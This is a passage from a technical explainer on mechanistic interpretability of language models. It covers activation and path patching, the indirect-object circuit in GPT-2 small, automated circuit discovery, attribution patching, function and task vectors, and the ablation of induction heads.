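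For the capitals task, the clean prompt could be "Greece : Athens, Italy : Rome, Japan :" and the corrupted prompt "Greece : Greek, Italy : Italian, Japan :". The model should answer "Tokyo" to one and "Japanese" to the other. The procedure is then:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save every head's output.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the answer.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one head's output with the saved one.
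4. Repeat step 3 for each head.

A head that only detects that Japan is a country produces similar output in both runs, so patching it changes little. To look for where the model retrieves the capital, a researcher would instead keep the examples and change "Japan" to "Peru".

The usual score is the logit difference, here the logit of "Tokyo" minus that of "Japanese". Suppose that it is 3 on the clean run, -1 on the corrupted run and 2 after patching one head. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the gain from patching by the gap between the two original runs:

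$$\text{share restored} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{2-(-1)}{3-(-1)} = 0.75$$

The head's clean output therefore restores 75% of the difference. (Function vectors rest on a similar test, with an average over many prompts in place of the output from one clean run.)

Patching can also go the other way, with a corrupted activation placed into the clean run. Patching clean into corrupted, or denoising, tests whether the activation is *sufficient* to restore the answer. Patching corrupted into clean, or noising, tests whether it is *necessary* to keep the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are not mirror images, and show why with two heads, A and B, that feed a third component:

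| What the third component needs | Restore A alone in the corrupted run | Corrupt A alone in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | no effect | answer breaks |
| Either A or B | answer returns | no effect |

A previous-token head and an induction head resemble the upper row because the circuit needs both. Two heads that do the same job in parallel resemble the lower row. A researcher who patches in only one direction will miss one of these arrangements.

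"Sufficient" also has a narrow meaning here, because a late component's clean output already reflects what earlier components did in the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", using one head that copies "Nobel" forward and one neuron that recognises the combination. Restoring the neuron's clean output is enough to bring back the answer, even though the neuron needs the head to produce that output in the first place.

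### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known use of these methods is Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, by 3.56 on average.

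The corrupted version of each sentence has three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", so no name is the obvious answer. Wang and colleagues also averaged activations over the corrupted sentences for mean ablation. One name occurs twice in every original sentence, so an average over the originals would have kept that clue.

They found 26 heads, in seven classes, that do most of the work:

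| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | the word after the first "John" | record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | the second "John" | attend to the first "John" and mark the name as repeated |
| Induction heads | 4 | the second "John" | attend to the word after the first "John" and also mark the name as repeated |
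| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | the last word | read this mark and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | the last word | attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | the last word | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | the last word | copy the name if the regular name movers are missing |

Ordinary patching could not have separated these roles, because a head in layer 3 that acts on the answer only through a head in layer 9 looks the same as one that acts on it directly. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which tests a single route from a sending head to a receiver:

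1. Run the original and the corrupted sentence, and save all activations.
2. Run the original sentence with the sender's output taken from the corrupted run. Hold every other head at its original output, let the MLPs recompute, and save what reaches the receiver.
3. Run the original sentence once more and change only the receiver's input to the saved value. Everything after the receiver recomputes as usual.

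The fall in the logit difference measures how much the route matters. Wang and colleagues started with the output as the receiver and found the name movers, whose attention to the right name averaged 0.59. They then used the name movers' queries as the receiver and found the S-inhibition heads. They found the duplicate-token heads and two of the induction heads by using the S-inhibition heads' values as the receiver, and the previous-token heads by using the induction heads' keys.

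The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, the repeated name and, more importantly, the position where it first occurred. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which both signals pointed to the other name, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to -3.16, so "John" now scored above "Mary" by almost as much as it had scored below.

The induction heads in this circuit give the S-inhibition heads the *position* of the first "John", a role that their induction scores don't reveal. Two of them have among the five highest induction scores in GPT-2 small, but the token after the first "John" in the example is "went", which isn't a useful answer. Patching the induction and duplicate-token heads with outputs from sentences with a different position had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. Using sentences that changed the repeated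 name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect.

If the account is right and the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should also confuse it. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they inserted a sentence about John instead, which made the text just as long, the rate was 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

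### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. This small drop understates how much these heads normally contribute to writing the answer, because other heads changed what they did after the removal. Eight backup name movers supplied much of the missing output, and one of the negative name movers even began to raise the score of the right name.

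Path patching found the name movers because it holds the other heads at their original outputs, so they can't react to the change. It therefore measures what a head contributes in a normal run. Ablation lets later heads react, so it measures how well the model performs without the head.

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network, but did not test this. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of the effect in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, ablating a head would show only about 30% of its importance. A small effect from removing a head is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

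### Faithfulness, and circuits that fit equally well

A list of important heads isn't yet an explanation of the behaviour, because the rest of the model might be doing just as much. Faithfulness tests this by ablating everything *outside* the circuit. If $F(M)$ is the average score of the full model and $F(C)$ the score with only the circuit left working, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(C)}{F(M)}$$

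Wang and colleagues reported a gap of 0.46 between the full model's logit difference, 3.56, and the circuit's. The circuit therefore keeps 3.10/3.56, or 87%, of the model's logit difference. They studied only attention heads and left all the MLPs in place, so the figure does not mean that 26 heads can do the task alone. The model could not do the task when all MLPs after the first layer were removed.

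Faithfulness can exceed 100%. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers scores higher than one that includes them, even though these heads are part of how the model works.

Nor does a high score show that a circuit is the only one that fits. Wang and colleagues compared theirs with a simpler circuit of 13 heads that had no backup or negative heads. It came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did. To separate the two, they used a stricter criterion called completeness. Remove the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit and from the full model, and the scores should stay close:

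$$\left| F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \right| \approx 0 \quad \text{for every } K \subseteq C$$

If a model has two parallel circuits for a task, either one alone is faithful. But a researcher who identifies only the first has an incomplete circuit, because removing all of it leaves the model with a working second one. The simpler circuit failed this completeness test when the researchers removed whole classes of heads or random sets, while the larger one passed. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09 even for the larger circuit, nearly as big as the original logit difference. By this test, the most thorough published account of a language-model circuit at that time was incomplete.

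### Automating the search

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand. Conmy and colleagues automated the repetitive part with ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It treats the model as a graph in which each edge is a connection from one component's output to a later component's input. Starting at the output and working backwards, the algorithm tries each edge in turn and replaces what it carries with the value from a corrupted input. It removes the edge for good if

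$$D_{\text{KL}}(M \,\|\, C_{\text{without edge}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(M \,\|\, C) < \tau$$

Here $C$ is the part of the graph that remains, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far its predictions are from the full model's, and $\tau$ is a threshold the researcher sets. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

One test of ACDC used sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It did less well at finding the negative name movers. It missed them when the score was the logit difference, because removing a harmful head raises that score. With the measure above, it recovered them only at very low thresholds.

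ACDC needs a new run of the model for every edge. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass, the calculation that gives gradients in training. If an edge carries $e_{\text{clean}}$ on the clean input and $e_{\text{corr}}$ on the corrupted one, the estimated change in a score $L$ is

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top} \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\right|_{e_{\text{clean}}}$$

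Attribution patching is a first-order approximation that uses the slope at the clean value for the whole distance to the corrupted value. Suppose the clean value of $e$ is 0, the corrupted value is 1, and the score is $L = 3 - 4e^2$. Patching lowers the score from 3 to -1, but the slope at $e = 0$ is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared the estimates with real patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The match was weak, with an $R^2$ of 0.27, and the estimates were typically about twice the true effects. Even so, keeping the edges with the largest estimates recovered the known circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, which suggests that the ranking can be useful even when the sizes are wrong. However, people found these known circuits, and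 both groups of researchers point out that such circuits contain errors. Syed and colleagues suggest using attribution patching to discard most edges and ACDC to check the rest.

The integrated-gradients version replaces the single slope with an average over $m$ points on the way from the clean input to the corrupted one:

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\right|_{\text{point } k}$$

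In the example, the slopes at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8 are -1, -3, -5 and -7. Their average, -4, is exactly right. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses this version for all its circuits because it approximates real patching more accurately. The method needs a few more passes, but still far fewer than one per edge.

### How the choice of test changes the result

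Zhang and Nanda varied the details of patching experiments while keeping the model and task the same. They compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One swaps a key word for a similar one, such as "the Eiffel Tower" for "the Colosseum". The other adds random noise to the word's embedding. In a test of where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, noise gave a clear peak in the middle MLP layers, while swapping words gave a peak between a fifth and a half as high.

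The indirect-object circuit suggests why. On clean sentences, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Swapping the names exchanges their roles but leaves this behaviour intact. With noise, the same heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then brings back only 49% of the logit difference, compared with 104% after a swap. The noise appears to have broken the mechanism as well as removed the information. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swaps wherever a suitable replacement exists. Suitable replacements are easier to find for words than for images.

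The results also depend on which words are corrupted. The tests found at most one of the three name movers when the second "John" was corrupted, but nearly all the tests found all three when the first "John" and "Mary" were corrupted.

The choice of score can also affect the result. Using probability can hide harmful heads, because a probability can't fall below zero. In the corrupted run of one experiment, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so patching a head could lower that average by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here meant a fall of at least 0.027. One of the two negative name movers missed this cut-off, although its effect was clear when measured by logit difference.

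Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the logit difference can make a patch look helpful when it only damages the model, because the corrupted run starts out strongly favoring the wrong answer. In the earlier example, a patch that destroyed all preference between "Tokyo" and "Japanese" would move the difference from -1 to 0. That would count as 25% restored, even though the patch added no information about the task. Checking the two logits separately reveals the damage.

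Testing heads one at a time can also miss what they do together. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a language model with 51 million parameters to recall a code word from earlier in the text. Four heads in the first layer attended strongly to the code word. Removing them one at a time lowered accuracy from 0.84 to between 0.60 and 0.83. Removing all four together lowered it to 0.15, a drop almost twice the sum of the four individual drops. Removing four other heads from the same layer made no difference.

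There are far too many possible groups of heads to test them all, so researchers have to guess which heads belong together, usually from their attention patterns.

### Do the same circuits recur in other language models?

Xu trained the 51-million-parameter model six times from different random starting weights. All six versions learned the task, but the method picked out different heads each time. In one version they were all in the first layer, and in the others they were in the last three layers. The same kinds of head could still recur across versions.

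In the companion paper *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested this on three language models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia and OLMo are ordinary transformers, while OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Xu selected heads by the attention patterns that earlier work had described, replaced their outputs with averages, and compared the damage with that from doing the same to random heads in the same layers. The table shows the group of heads that mattered most for each task and the change in accuracy in percentage points.

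| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | previous-token heads (-82) | S-inhibition heads (-32) | name movers (-18) |
| A later year | heads that attend to the first year (-69) | same type, but accuracy barely changes (-1) | previous-token heads (-6) |
| Next item in a series | heads chosen for attending to the current item (-38) | same type (-81) | previous-token heads (-58) |
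| Which person lives in which city | induction and other heads (-16) | previous-token heads (-32) | previous-token heads (-38) |

On the indirect-object task, each model depended most on a different class of head. Pythia has heads that attend to the right name, as name movers should, but removing them raised accuracy by 7 points. In OLMoE, removing the previous-token heads raised accuracy by 26 points. The classes from GPT-2 small were useful for deciding what to look for, but they didn't predict which heads a model would depend on.

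Xu concludes that no two of the 12 combinations have the same main group with a comparable effect. That seems slightly too strong, since OLMo and OLMoE both depended mostly on previous-token heads for the last task, and to a similar degree. Some figures, such as OLMo's 81-point fall, are also less informative than they look. That fall came from removing five heads in the first layer, where removing five random heads caused a 58-point fall on average. Xu also started from known attention patterns, so the study would have missed a circuit with an unfamiliar pattern.

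The apparent effect of an ablation also depends on the score used. Removing OLMoE's S-inhibition heads left its accuracy on the indirect-object task unchanged but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. Someone who measured only accuracy would conclude that the model doesn't use these heads.

Xu also reports that GPT-2 small can't do the indirect-object task, preferring the right name only 57% of the time. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' figure of 99.3%, but probably concerns a different model. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* lists its 124-million-parameter GPT-2 as a reproduction trained on different data. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts GPT-2 small's accuracy at 79.7%. This may differ from 99.3% because of how accuracy is counted, since a model can rank the right name above the wrong one but below a word such as "the". OLMoE, for example, prefers the right name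 99.6% of the time but gives it as its top answer only 58.6% of the time.

Simple induction seems to recur more reliably. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, removing a small group of induction heads, usually three to six, largely destroyed the ability to continue a repeated pair of random tokens in every natural-text model where Xu tested this. The evidence is weaker for the billion-parameter models, because their accuracy was only 1% to 5% before the heads were removed, so even a small drop could bring it to zero.

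Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, measured the loss on the repeated token instead. Removing 80% of the benefit from repetition required ablating 22 heads in Pythia 1.4B and 28 in Pythia 6.9B, but only two to six in three Qwen2.5 models. For the indirect-object task, it took two to five heads in Pythia and one in Qwen2.5. Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention, a design in Qwen2.5 in which several heads share the same keys and values, but acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data and methods. The counts also may not be comparable. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, six heads share each set of values, so removing one set disables all six. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the decisive head for the indirect-object task was in the first layer, where damage could spread to almost anything the model does. The random control used a head from a middle layer,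 so it doesn't rule out such general damage.

Researchers have also traced the indirect-object task in Mamba, a language model that processes text through a running state instead of attention. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes how a version with 370 million parameters shifts information about each name one position forward and does the key operations in the state of its 39th layer. Its answers resemble those of GPT-2 small, but it has no name movers or S-inhibition heads because it has no attention heads.

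## Function vectors: heads that carry the task

An induction head helps when the answer, or something like it, already appears in the prompt. In the capitals prompt, the answer "Tokyo" doesn't appear and has to come from the weights. According to a second account of in-context learning, which covers tasks like this one, certain heads condense the examples into a vector at the last position, and later layers apply the task that the vector encodes to the query.

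In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues first ran a rough test. They recorded GPT-J's residual stream at the last token of many antonym prompts, averaged it, and added the average at layer 12 while the model processed a new word with no examples. The model then gave the word's opposite 24.3% of the time. The average evidently contained some encoding of the task, so they next looked for the heads that produced it.

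### From head outputs to a function vector

The procedure is activation patching with averages:

1. For one task, collect 100 prompts with ten examples each that the model answers correctly. Average each head's output at the last token over these prompts.
2. Take 25 new prompts and shuffle the examples' answers, as in "Greece : Lima, Peru : Rome, Italy : Athens, Japan :". The format and the kind of answer stay the same, but the pairs no longer show the relation.
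3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output at the last token with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Do this for every head, and average the rise over prompts and tasks. This average is the head's function-vector score.
5. Keep the heads with the highest scores, and add up their averages for one task.

In symbols, if $\bar a_h^t$ is the average output of head $h$ on task $t$, $\tilde p$ is a shuffled prompt and $y$ is its right answer, then

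$$\text{score}(h) = \operatorname*{mean}_{t,\,\tilde p}\Big[ P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a_h := \bar a_h^t) - P(y \mid \tilde p) \Big], \qquad v_t = \sum_{h \in \text{top heads}} \bar a_h^t$$

Suppose that a model has three heads and a residual stream of only two numbers. On two clean capitals prompts, head A writes (4, 0) and (6, 2), so its average is (5, 1). On a shuffled prompt ending in "Japan :", the model gives "Tokyo" a probability of 0.10. With head A's output replaced by (5, 1), the probability is 0.18, a rise of 0.08. Repeating this for the other heads and for a prompt ending in "Peru :" might give:

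| Head | Average output | Rise for "Tokyo" | Rise for "Lima" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 1) | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| B | (2, 3) | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| C | (0, 4) | 0.00 | -0.02 | -0.01 |

Keeping A and B gives the function vector (5, 1) + (2, 3) = (7, 4). To test it, a researcher adds (7, 4) to the residual stream at the last token of "Japan :", a prompt with no examples. In the real procedure, the scores are averages over many tasks, so a model has one set of function-vector heads. The vector still differs between tasks because these heads have different average outputs on each.

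Averaging mostly removes information about the particular countries, which change from prompt to prompt, and keeps what the prompts share. That includes the language and layout as well as the task.

Measured scores are small. The best head in GPT-J raised the right answer's probability by about 0.05, and the best in Llama 2 70B by about 0.04, so no head restores a task alone. For most tasks in GPT-J, the benefit levelled off after about ten of the model's 448 heads were added. For Llama 2 70B, Todd and colleagues used 100 of the 5,120 heads. Most of the high-scoring heads were in the middle layers.

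### What the vector can do

The main tests used six tasks: finding antonyms, capitalising words, naming countries' capitals, translating English to French, putting verbs in the past tense and making nouns plural. The researchers added each vector about a third of the way through the model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Shuffled examples | With the vector | No examples | With the vector |
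|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly with ten proper examples, so they show how much of that ability the vector recovers. Including the other queries changed the results little. The columns without examples are the harder test, since shuffled examples still show the format and the range of possible answers. On 34 further tasks without examples, the vectors brought GPT-J to 46.1% accuracy and Llama 2 70B to 74.2%. They had little effect on a few tasks in GPT-J, such as synonyms and sentiment.

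The vectors also work in ordinary prose. GPT-J continues "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese, but continues with Amsterdam when the capitals vector is added. Over all the countries tested with this sentence, adding the vector raised the rate at which GPT-J named the capital within ten tokens from 7.4% to 72.4%.

The capitals vector might only make capitals more likely in general. Heads that merely copied the examples' answers would also average out to a blend of capitals, and the words the vector boosts most are indeed "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". To test this, Todd and colleagues built other vectors that boosted the same top 100 words by the same amounts. For capitals, such a vector reached 58.1%, compared with 83.2% for the original, so a general push towards capitals could explain much of that result. For antonyms, it reached only 4.8%, compared with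 48.2%.

Antonyms also show that the vector must trigger some computation in later layers, rather than simply shift one word's embedding to another's. If adding $v$ turned "big" into "small" and "small" into "big", adding it twice would change nothing, so $v$ would be zero. Reliance on later layers fits the finding that adding the vector beyond roughly two-thirds of the way through the model has almost no effect.

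Some function vectors can be combined to make a vector for a new task. Starting with "name the capital of the first country", subtracting "copy the first item" and adding "copy the last item" should give "name the capital of the last country". In GPT-J, this sum was right 60% of the time, compared with 32% for prompting with ten examples and 15% for a function vector extracted directly for the task. But the method is unreliable. In Llama 2 13B, the same sum was right 37% of the time and the direct vector 73%. In GPT-J, the sum for translating the last word into French was right 6% of the time.

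### The same task in another format

Function vectors for the same task can differ with the prompt's format. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared vectors from open-ended questions in English and in another language, and from multiple-choice questions, using seven relations and four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. For the same relation, vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal, whereas vectors that encoded only the task should be similar.

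The difference affects what the model outputs. In one test, the prompt mixed antonyms with French translations and ended in "salty". Adding the antonym vector from English open-ended prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. Adding the vector from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because answers in those prompts start with one.

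Opiełka and colleagues also searched for heads that gave similar outputs for prompts with the same relation, regardless of format. In every model, the top five such heads did not overlap with the top five function-vector heads. Vectors made from these heads raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever of the three formats they came from, but on most tasks they had weaker effects than a function vector from the matching format. The antonym function vector is therefore better described as "give the opposite, as a single English word" than as "opposite".

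This is consistent with the transfer to ordinary prose, where the expected answer was still an English word. Function vectors extracted from written instructions also rely on partly different heads than function vectors extracted from examples, according to *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025).

### Replacing the whole state instead

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested a similar idea without singling out any heads. In the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", for example, they replaced the query "Corn" with a dummy, "Plum", to keep the real query out of the vector. They saved the whole residual stream at the last arrow after some layer $L$. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and overwrote the state at the arrow, after the same layer, with the saved one. In later layers,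 the model could still read "Corn" from its own position, but information about the task could come only from the inserted state.

This method kept about 80–90% of normal few-shot accuracy across 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. With the query alone, the models reached only 10–20%. The best layer was always an intermediate one.

Hendel and colleagues show that by a middle layer, the last position holds enough information about the task for the later layers to continue without the examples. Because their vector is a whole layer's output, like the one in Luo and colleagues' experiment, it can't show which components matter, and it may carry traces of the dummy query. The function-vector method identifies particular heads, but it omits the MLPs and averages away anything specific to one prompt. Researchers have since adapted both methods to models that take images.

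In GPT-J without examples, Todd and colleagues' function vector scored 57.5%, while their whole-state average scored 9.5%. This is not a fair test of Hendel and colleagues' method, because Todd and colleagues added an average at a fixed layer, whereas Hendel and colleagues replaced the state at whichever layer worked best.

### How the heads differ from induction heads

Attention patterns on few-shot prompts don't distinguish function-vector heads from ordinary induction heads. At the last colon of "Greece : Athens, Italy : Rome, Japan :", an induction head should attend to the tokens that followed the earlier colons, "Athens" and "Rome", and function-vector heads attend to the same tokens.

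Function-vector heads and induction heads overlap only partly. Using repeated random tokens to test for induction, Todd and colleagues found that three of GPT-J's ten top function-vector heads had high induction scores (0.49, 0.56 and 0.31). Several of the others showed no induction pattern, and some heads with high induction scores had little effect on few-shot answers.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) suggests what some function-vector heads compute. The researchers gave Llama 3 70B sequences of random words that followed the pattern ABA or ABB. After two complete examples, the model completed a third correctly 95% of the time. Because the words were random and never recurred between examples, the model could not find the answer by recalling stored facts or copying a word from the first two examples.

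Their patching experiment used pairs of prompts like these, shortened here to one example each:

- "cup tree cup, salt moon", where the rule is ABA and the answer is "salt".
- "tree cup cup, moon salt", where the rule is ABB and the answer is also "salt".

We can test what a head carries by copying its output at the last position from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the head carries the word "salt", the answer should stay the same. If it carries "repeat the second item", the answer should change to "moon", which is not the answer to either original prompt.

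Some heads in the middle layers pushed the model towards the second outcome. The researchers call them symbolic induction heads and place them in a three-stage circuit. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads attend from an example's third word to the matching earlier word and record its place in the pattern. At the last position, symbolic induction heads read these records from the examples and predict which place comes next. Retrieval heads in later layers then find the word in that place and copy it. The first two kinds of head also kept some information about the words themselves, so they did not fully separate a word's place from its identity.

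Across the model's heads, the patching score for symbolic induction correlated strongly with the function-vector score (r = 0.82) but barely with the ordinary induction score (r = 0.13). Yang, Campbell and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same. That may be too strong a conclusion from one model and one kind of rule, especially since the symbolic induction and function-vector scores both come from patching at the last position, while the ordinary induction score measures attention. Still, the correlation supports a version of Olsson and colleagues' looser rule, in which a head matches roles instead of tokens. An induction score based on literal repeats would not detect such a head.

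### One vector as one blended example

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that an injected task vector acts like a single example, made by blending the real ones. They derive a limit from this in a simplified transformer, whose attention has no softmax and which has no MLPs. Given examples $(x_i, y_i)$, one layer of such a model can predict the answer to a query $x$ as

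$$\hat y = W x, \qquad W \propto \sum_i y_i x_i^{\top}$$

Each example adds a matrix of rank one, so several examples together can express a richer mapping. A task vector supplies only one blended input $\bar x$ and one blended output $\bar y$. Then $W = \bar y\,\bar x^{\top}$, and

$$W x = \bar y\,(\bar x \cdot x)$$

Whatever the query is, the prediction is a multiple of $\bar y$.

This is a problem for tasks that run in both directions, such as "a → A, B → b, c → C", which switches the case of each letter. $W$ would need to satisfy both $Wx = y$ and $Wy = x$. Both $x$ and $y$ must be multiples of $\bar y$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying $W$ twice multiplies $x$ by $c^2$ and must return $x$, so $c$ is 1 or -1. The only possible two-way mappings are therefore copying ($y = x$) and negation ($y = -x$).

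Llama 7B behaved much as this predicts, with task vectors of Hendel and colleagues' kind. The vectors gave an accuracy of 0.91 for turning letters into upper case and 0.99 for lower case, but 0.55 when the task mixed the two. With ten real examples, the model scored 1.00 on the mixed task. For switching between singular and plural, the vector scored 0.51 and real examples 0.76. The exceptions were copying, at 0.98, and antonyms, at 0.73 compared with 0.83 for real examples. Antonyms fit if opposites have roughly opposite representations. (The earlier argument that no fixed *addition* can swap two words still holds, since negation is a multiplication.)

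Real language models can easily produce both "Tokyo" and "Lima" from a single task vector, presumably because later layers look up the capital. This would be impossible if every prediction were a multiple of one vector, so the formula can't hold literally for real models. The result is proved for the simplified model, but it also correctly predicts where real models fail. Injecting a separate vector at every arrow of a few-shot prompt should act like blending several examples, but in Llama 13B it raised accuracy on two-way tasks by only one or two percentage points over injecting one vector.

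### Scaling as well as adding

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, identify something else that a fixed added vector leaves out. Let $u$ be a head's output at some position when examples are present, and $u'$ its output when it can't attend to them. Then

$$u = w\,u' + b$$

Here $w$ is the share of attention on tokens outside the examples, and $b$ is what the head reads from the examples. This is exact for any head because the softmax makes the attention weights sum to 1. Any attention to the examples therefore reduces attention to the rest of the prompt.

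Suppose a head puts 0.7 of its attention on the examples and reads an average value of 2 from them, so $w = 0.3$ and $b = 1.4$. If its output without examples would be 10, its output with them is 4.4, a change of -5.6. If its output without examples would be 4, its output with them is 2.6, a change of -1.4. Adding a fixed vector would make the same change in both cases.

A task operator consists of values of $w$ and $b$ averaged over a set of prompts. The averaging makes the equation only approximate. The researchers apply the operator to every head of a model that sees no examples, at the query's words, the last position, and each word of the answer.

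On a task that involved reversing a sequence, Llama 3.1 8B scored 48.4% with eight examples and 51.6% with the task operator, but only 6.3% with either a task vector or a function vector. The gaps were much smaller on simple tasks such as translation, where the function vector scored 64.1% and the operator 71.9%.

Part of the advantage comes from intervening at more positions rather than from scaling. In Qwen3-4B, applying the operator only at the fixed words of the prompt template reduced its score on the reversal task from 39.1% to 7.8%, so the extra positions accounted for most of the gain on that task. At the template positions, scaling alone and addition alone both scored zero on the translation and letter tasks. Xiong and colleagues infer that the two parts only work together. But in the same model, function vectors scored 94.5% at converting text to upper case, a task on which the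 addition-only operator scored zero. Addition can evidently work when it involves a few well-chosen heads and one layer, but it fails when applied to every head in every layer without the scaling.

### Does the model use the vector when it reads examples?

That a vector can trigger a task does not show that the model normally performs the task this way. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, make the gap plain. They did not extract a vector from examples at all, but trained one by gradient descent to make Llama 3.1 8B give the right answers. Added at an early layer, it matched or beat the model's average accuracy with eight examples over seven datasets. Such vectors even worked to some extent in late layers, where extracted ones fail. So a model can respond to vectors that no prompt ever produced in it. (In both cases, the effect came mainly through the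 output-value parts of later heads, which read the vector and pass on a transformed version.)

Better evidence comes from interventions made while the examples are present. Hendel and colleagues gave LLaMA examples of one task and inserted the task vector of another. When the examples put verbs into the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When the examples gave the last item of a list and the vector was for the first, it produced the first item 78% of the time. The later layers could still attend to the examples, but the output mostly matched the vector's task. However, the insertion overwrote any information about the original task already present at that position. The experiment shows that later layers seldom recover the task from the examples again, but it does not show that the overwritten state had the same form as a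 function vector.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, looked at how the vector forms in a normal run. Instead of averaging over prompts, they summed the outputs of the function-vector heads on one prompt. They then let the last position attend only to the query and one example at a time, which gave a separate vector $v_i$ for each example. In Gemma 2 2B, the full vector was close to a weighted sum:

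$$v \approx \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The original and reconstructed vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, even though the weights depended only on an example's position in the prompt. Adding the reconstructed vector to a prompt without examples also produced most of the original vector's effect.

In prompts that mixed ambiguous and clear examples, the function-vector heads attended more to the clear ones. "Singapore : Singapore", for instance, is ambiguous because it fits both "name the capital" and "copy the word", while "Japan : Tokyo" fits only the first. The preference for clear examples disappeared when the researchers replaced the keys of the ambiguous examples with keys from clear ones. It was also weaker when they blocked attention between examples, so earlier heads must help by comparing the examples before the function-vector heads read them. This is what one would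 expect if the model itself used the vector for in-context learning, and the vector were not just a way to trigger a task from outside.

To test whether the model needs its symbolic induction heads, Yang, Campbell and colleagues removed them on the ABA and ABB rules, starting with the highest-scoring. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to almost zero. When they instead removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove nearly every head in the model to get the same drop.

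## Induction heads or function-vector heads: what ablation shows

Researchers who removed attention heads from language models disagree about whether few-shot learning depends on induction heads. Some found that it collapses without them, while others found that removing them hardly affects it in larger models as long as the function-vector heads are kept.

### The case for induction heads

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) removed the heads with the highest induction scores from two language models, Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads). They removed the top 1% or 3% (10 or 31 heads in Llama) by replacing each head's output with its average output over unrelated text. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

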